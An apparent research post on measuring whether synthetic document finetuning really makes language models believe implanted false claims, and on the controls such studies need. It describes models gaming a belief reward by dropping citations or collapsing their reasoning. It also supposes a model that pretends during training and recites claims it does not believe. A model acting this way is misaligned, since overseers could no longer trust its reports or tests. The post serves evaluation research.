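Suppose training raises belief in the cake claim from 5% to 80%, and belief in other false cooking claims from 5% to 30%. Subtracting the 25-point rise in the other claims from the 75-point rise in the cake claim leaves a specific effect of 50 percentage points. The alias experiments of Krasheninnikov and colleagues include a similar correction. Their internalisation gap compares two groups of aliases within one trained model, so credulity that raised both scores equally would cancel out. Sturgeon and colleagues' rejected falsehoods serve a similar purpose. The finetuned personas defended only 0.5%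 of them, so they had not become willing to defend just any claim.

### When the test becomes the target

Sutradhar and Roger's reinforcement learning stage rewarded the model for using a claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. The model could earn that reward by starting to treat the claim as true, or by continuing to treat it as an instruction but no longer saying so. The reward depends only on the text of the answer, so it can't favour the first change over the second.

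A made-up example shows how much this can distort the score. Suppose a model follows a claim in all of 100 answers, 30 times because it believes the claim and 70 times because it is complying with the prompt. It cites the prompt in 63 of the 70 compliant answers and in none of the other 30.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that come from belief | 30 | 30 |
| Answers that come from compliance, with citation | 63 | 0 |
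| Answers that come from compliance, without citation | 7 | 70 |
| Belief rate (answers without citation) | 37% | 100% |
| Share of the counted answers that come from belief | 81% | 30% |

The measured belief rate nearly triples, although the model believes the claim no more often than before. A missing citation was fairly good evidence of belief until the training removed the citations.

Something close to this happened in one of Sutradhar and Roger's unsuccessful runs. At a high learning rate, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning, which left it almost nowhere to mention the prompt, and it reached a perfect belief rate of 1.0. In another early version, which required a minimum length of reasoning, 17% of the answers that earned the reward did not show genuine belief. The researchers lowered the learning rate and added ordinary questions with the original model's answers. This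 prevented the collapse in reasoning but didn't change what the reward measures.

The best control is a measure that played no part in training. Sutradhar and Roger had several. Two of them, the push-back test and the questions that assumed the truth, suggested less internalisation than the belief rate did.

Researchers can also fit a method to a test without training the model on that test. Slocum and colleagues developed their SDF recipe by repeatedly trying it on Llama 3 70B, which then showed the strongest belief of the open models they compared. Gemma and Qwen 3 sometimes scored about 20% lower on two of the measures. Slocum and colleagues say they can't tell whether Llama is easier to convince or the recipe suits Llama and those measures particularly well. Testing the finished recipe on new models, new claims and new kinds of question would help to distinguish these explanations.

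### Could a model recognise an implanted claim?

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an essay about training models on invented stories of well-behaved AIs, argues that models should easily spot these stories because nothing else in the training data refers to the people and events in them, and because language models are good at working out where a text comes from. The essay cites the alias experiments as evidence that a model can learn differently from documents it finds less reliable.

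Recognising that a document is synthetic would undermine a belief test only if the model also treated this as a reason to doubt the claim, either during training or when later recalling what it read. Llama 3.3 70B comes to believe claims even from documents that it can recognise as synthetic.

Slocum and colleagues also told finetuned models that their recent training had included false information and asked them to identify it. Models trained on synthetic documents alone sometimes named the subject of the implanted claim, but they named it about as often when asked about recent *true* information. Training had apparently made the subject easy to recall without leading the models to mark it as false. Mixing web pages into the training data and adding a tag to each document left the models almost unable to name the subject.

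The finetuned model identified the implanted claim more accurately when a second model helped it investigate itself over four turns. Asking whether it had any surprising beliefs also worked, probably because the documents had so often described the claim as surprising. These results show that a model can retrieve an implanted claim when given the right cue, but not that it doubts the claim.

So far, larger models have not been more resistant. This was true of the open models and the GPT-4.1 family, which Slocum and colleagues trained on conversations because they couldn't train it on plain documents. The largest GPT-4.1 model showed the strongest belief. Teaching a model how SDF works made no difference to its resistance either.

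These results are encouraging for researchers who want to use SDF, but they come from models much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. Sutradhar and Roger expect belief to become harder to instil as models gain firmer prior knowledge and more insight into their own states. Slocum and colleagues found that models did not come to believe false claims when the training conversations told them to pretend. A model that pretended during training without being told to could therefore learn to recite a claim without believing it. Its answers to simple questions might look the same as those of a model that believed the claim.

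### What a convincing study would include

Each control below rules out a different explanation for a high score.

| Control | What it helps to rule out | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Give the original model the same tests | A score that was high before training | Slocum and colleagues; Sutradhar and Roger; Sturgeon and colleagues |
| Tell the original model to pretend, then tell it to answer honestly | Role-play that depends on an instruction | Slocum and colleagues |
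| Repeat the questions under different names | A belief that belongs to one character | *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* |
| Test false claims or invented things that were not in training | General credulity | Sutradhar and Roger; Sturgeon and colleagues |
| Use measures that had no role in the reward | Training to the test | Sutradhar and Roger, in part |
| Implant true claims in the same way | Signals that only reflect synthetic text | Slocum and colleagues, for their adversarial probes |
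| Ask the model what it was recently taught, both true and false | Recognition of the claim as false | Slocum and colleagues |

Slocum and colleagues used the most controls, but not all on the same models. They compared SDF with pretending in one model and implanted true claims in another, much smaller one, so a model that passed one control might have failed the other.

Most of these controls need only extra questions. The full real-or-invented test has 96 entities, including the famous fictions and their real counterparts, and nine versions of each question. Adding it to a study of implanted claims would take 864 short prompts per model and no further training.
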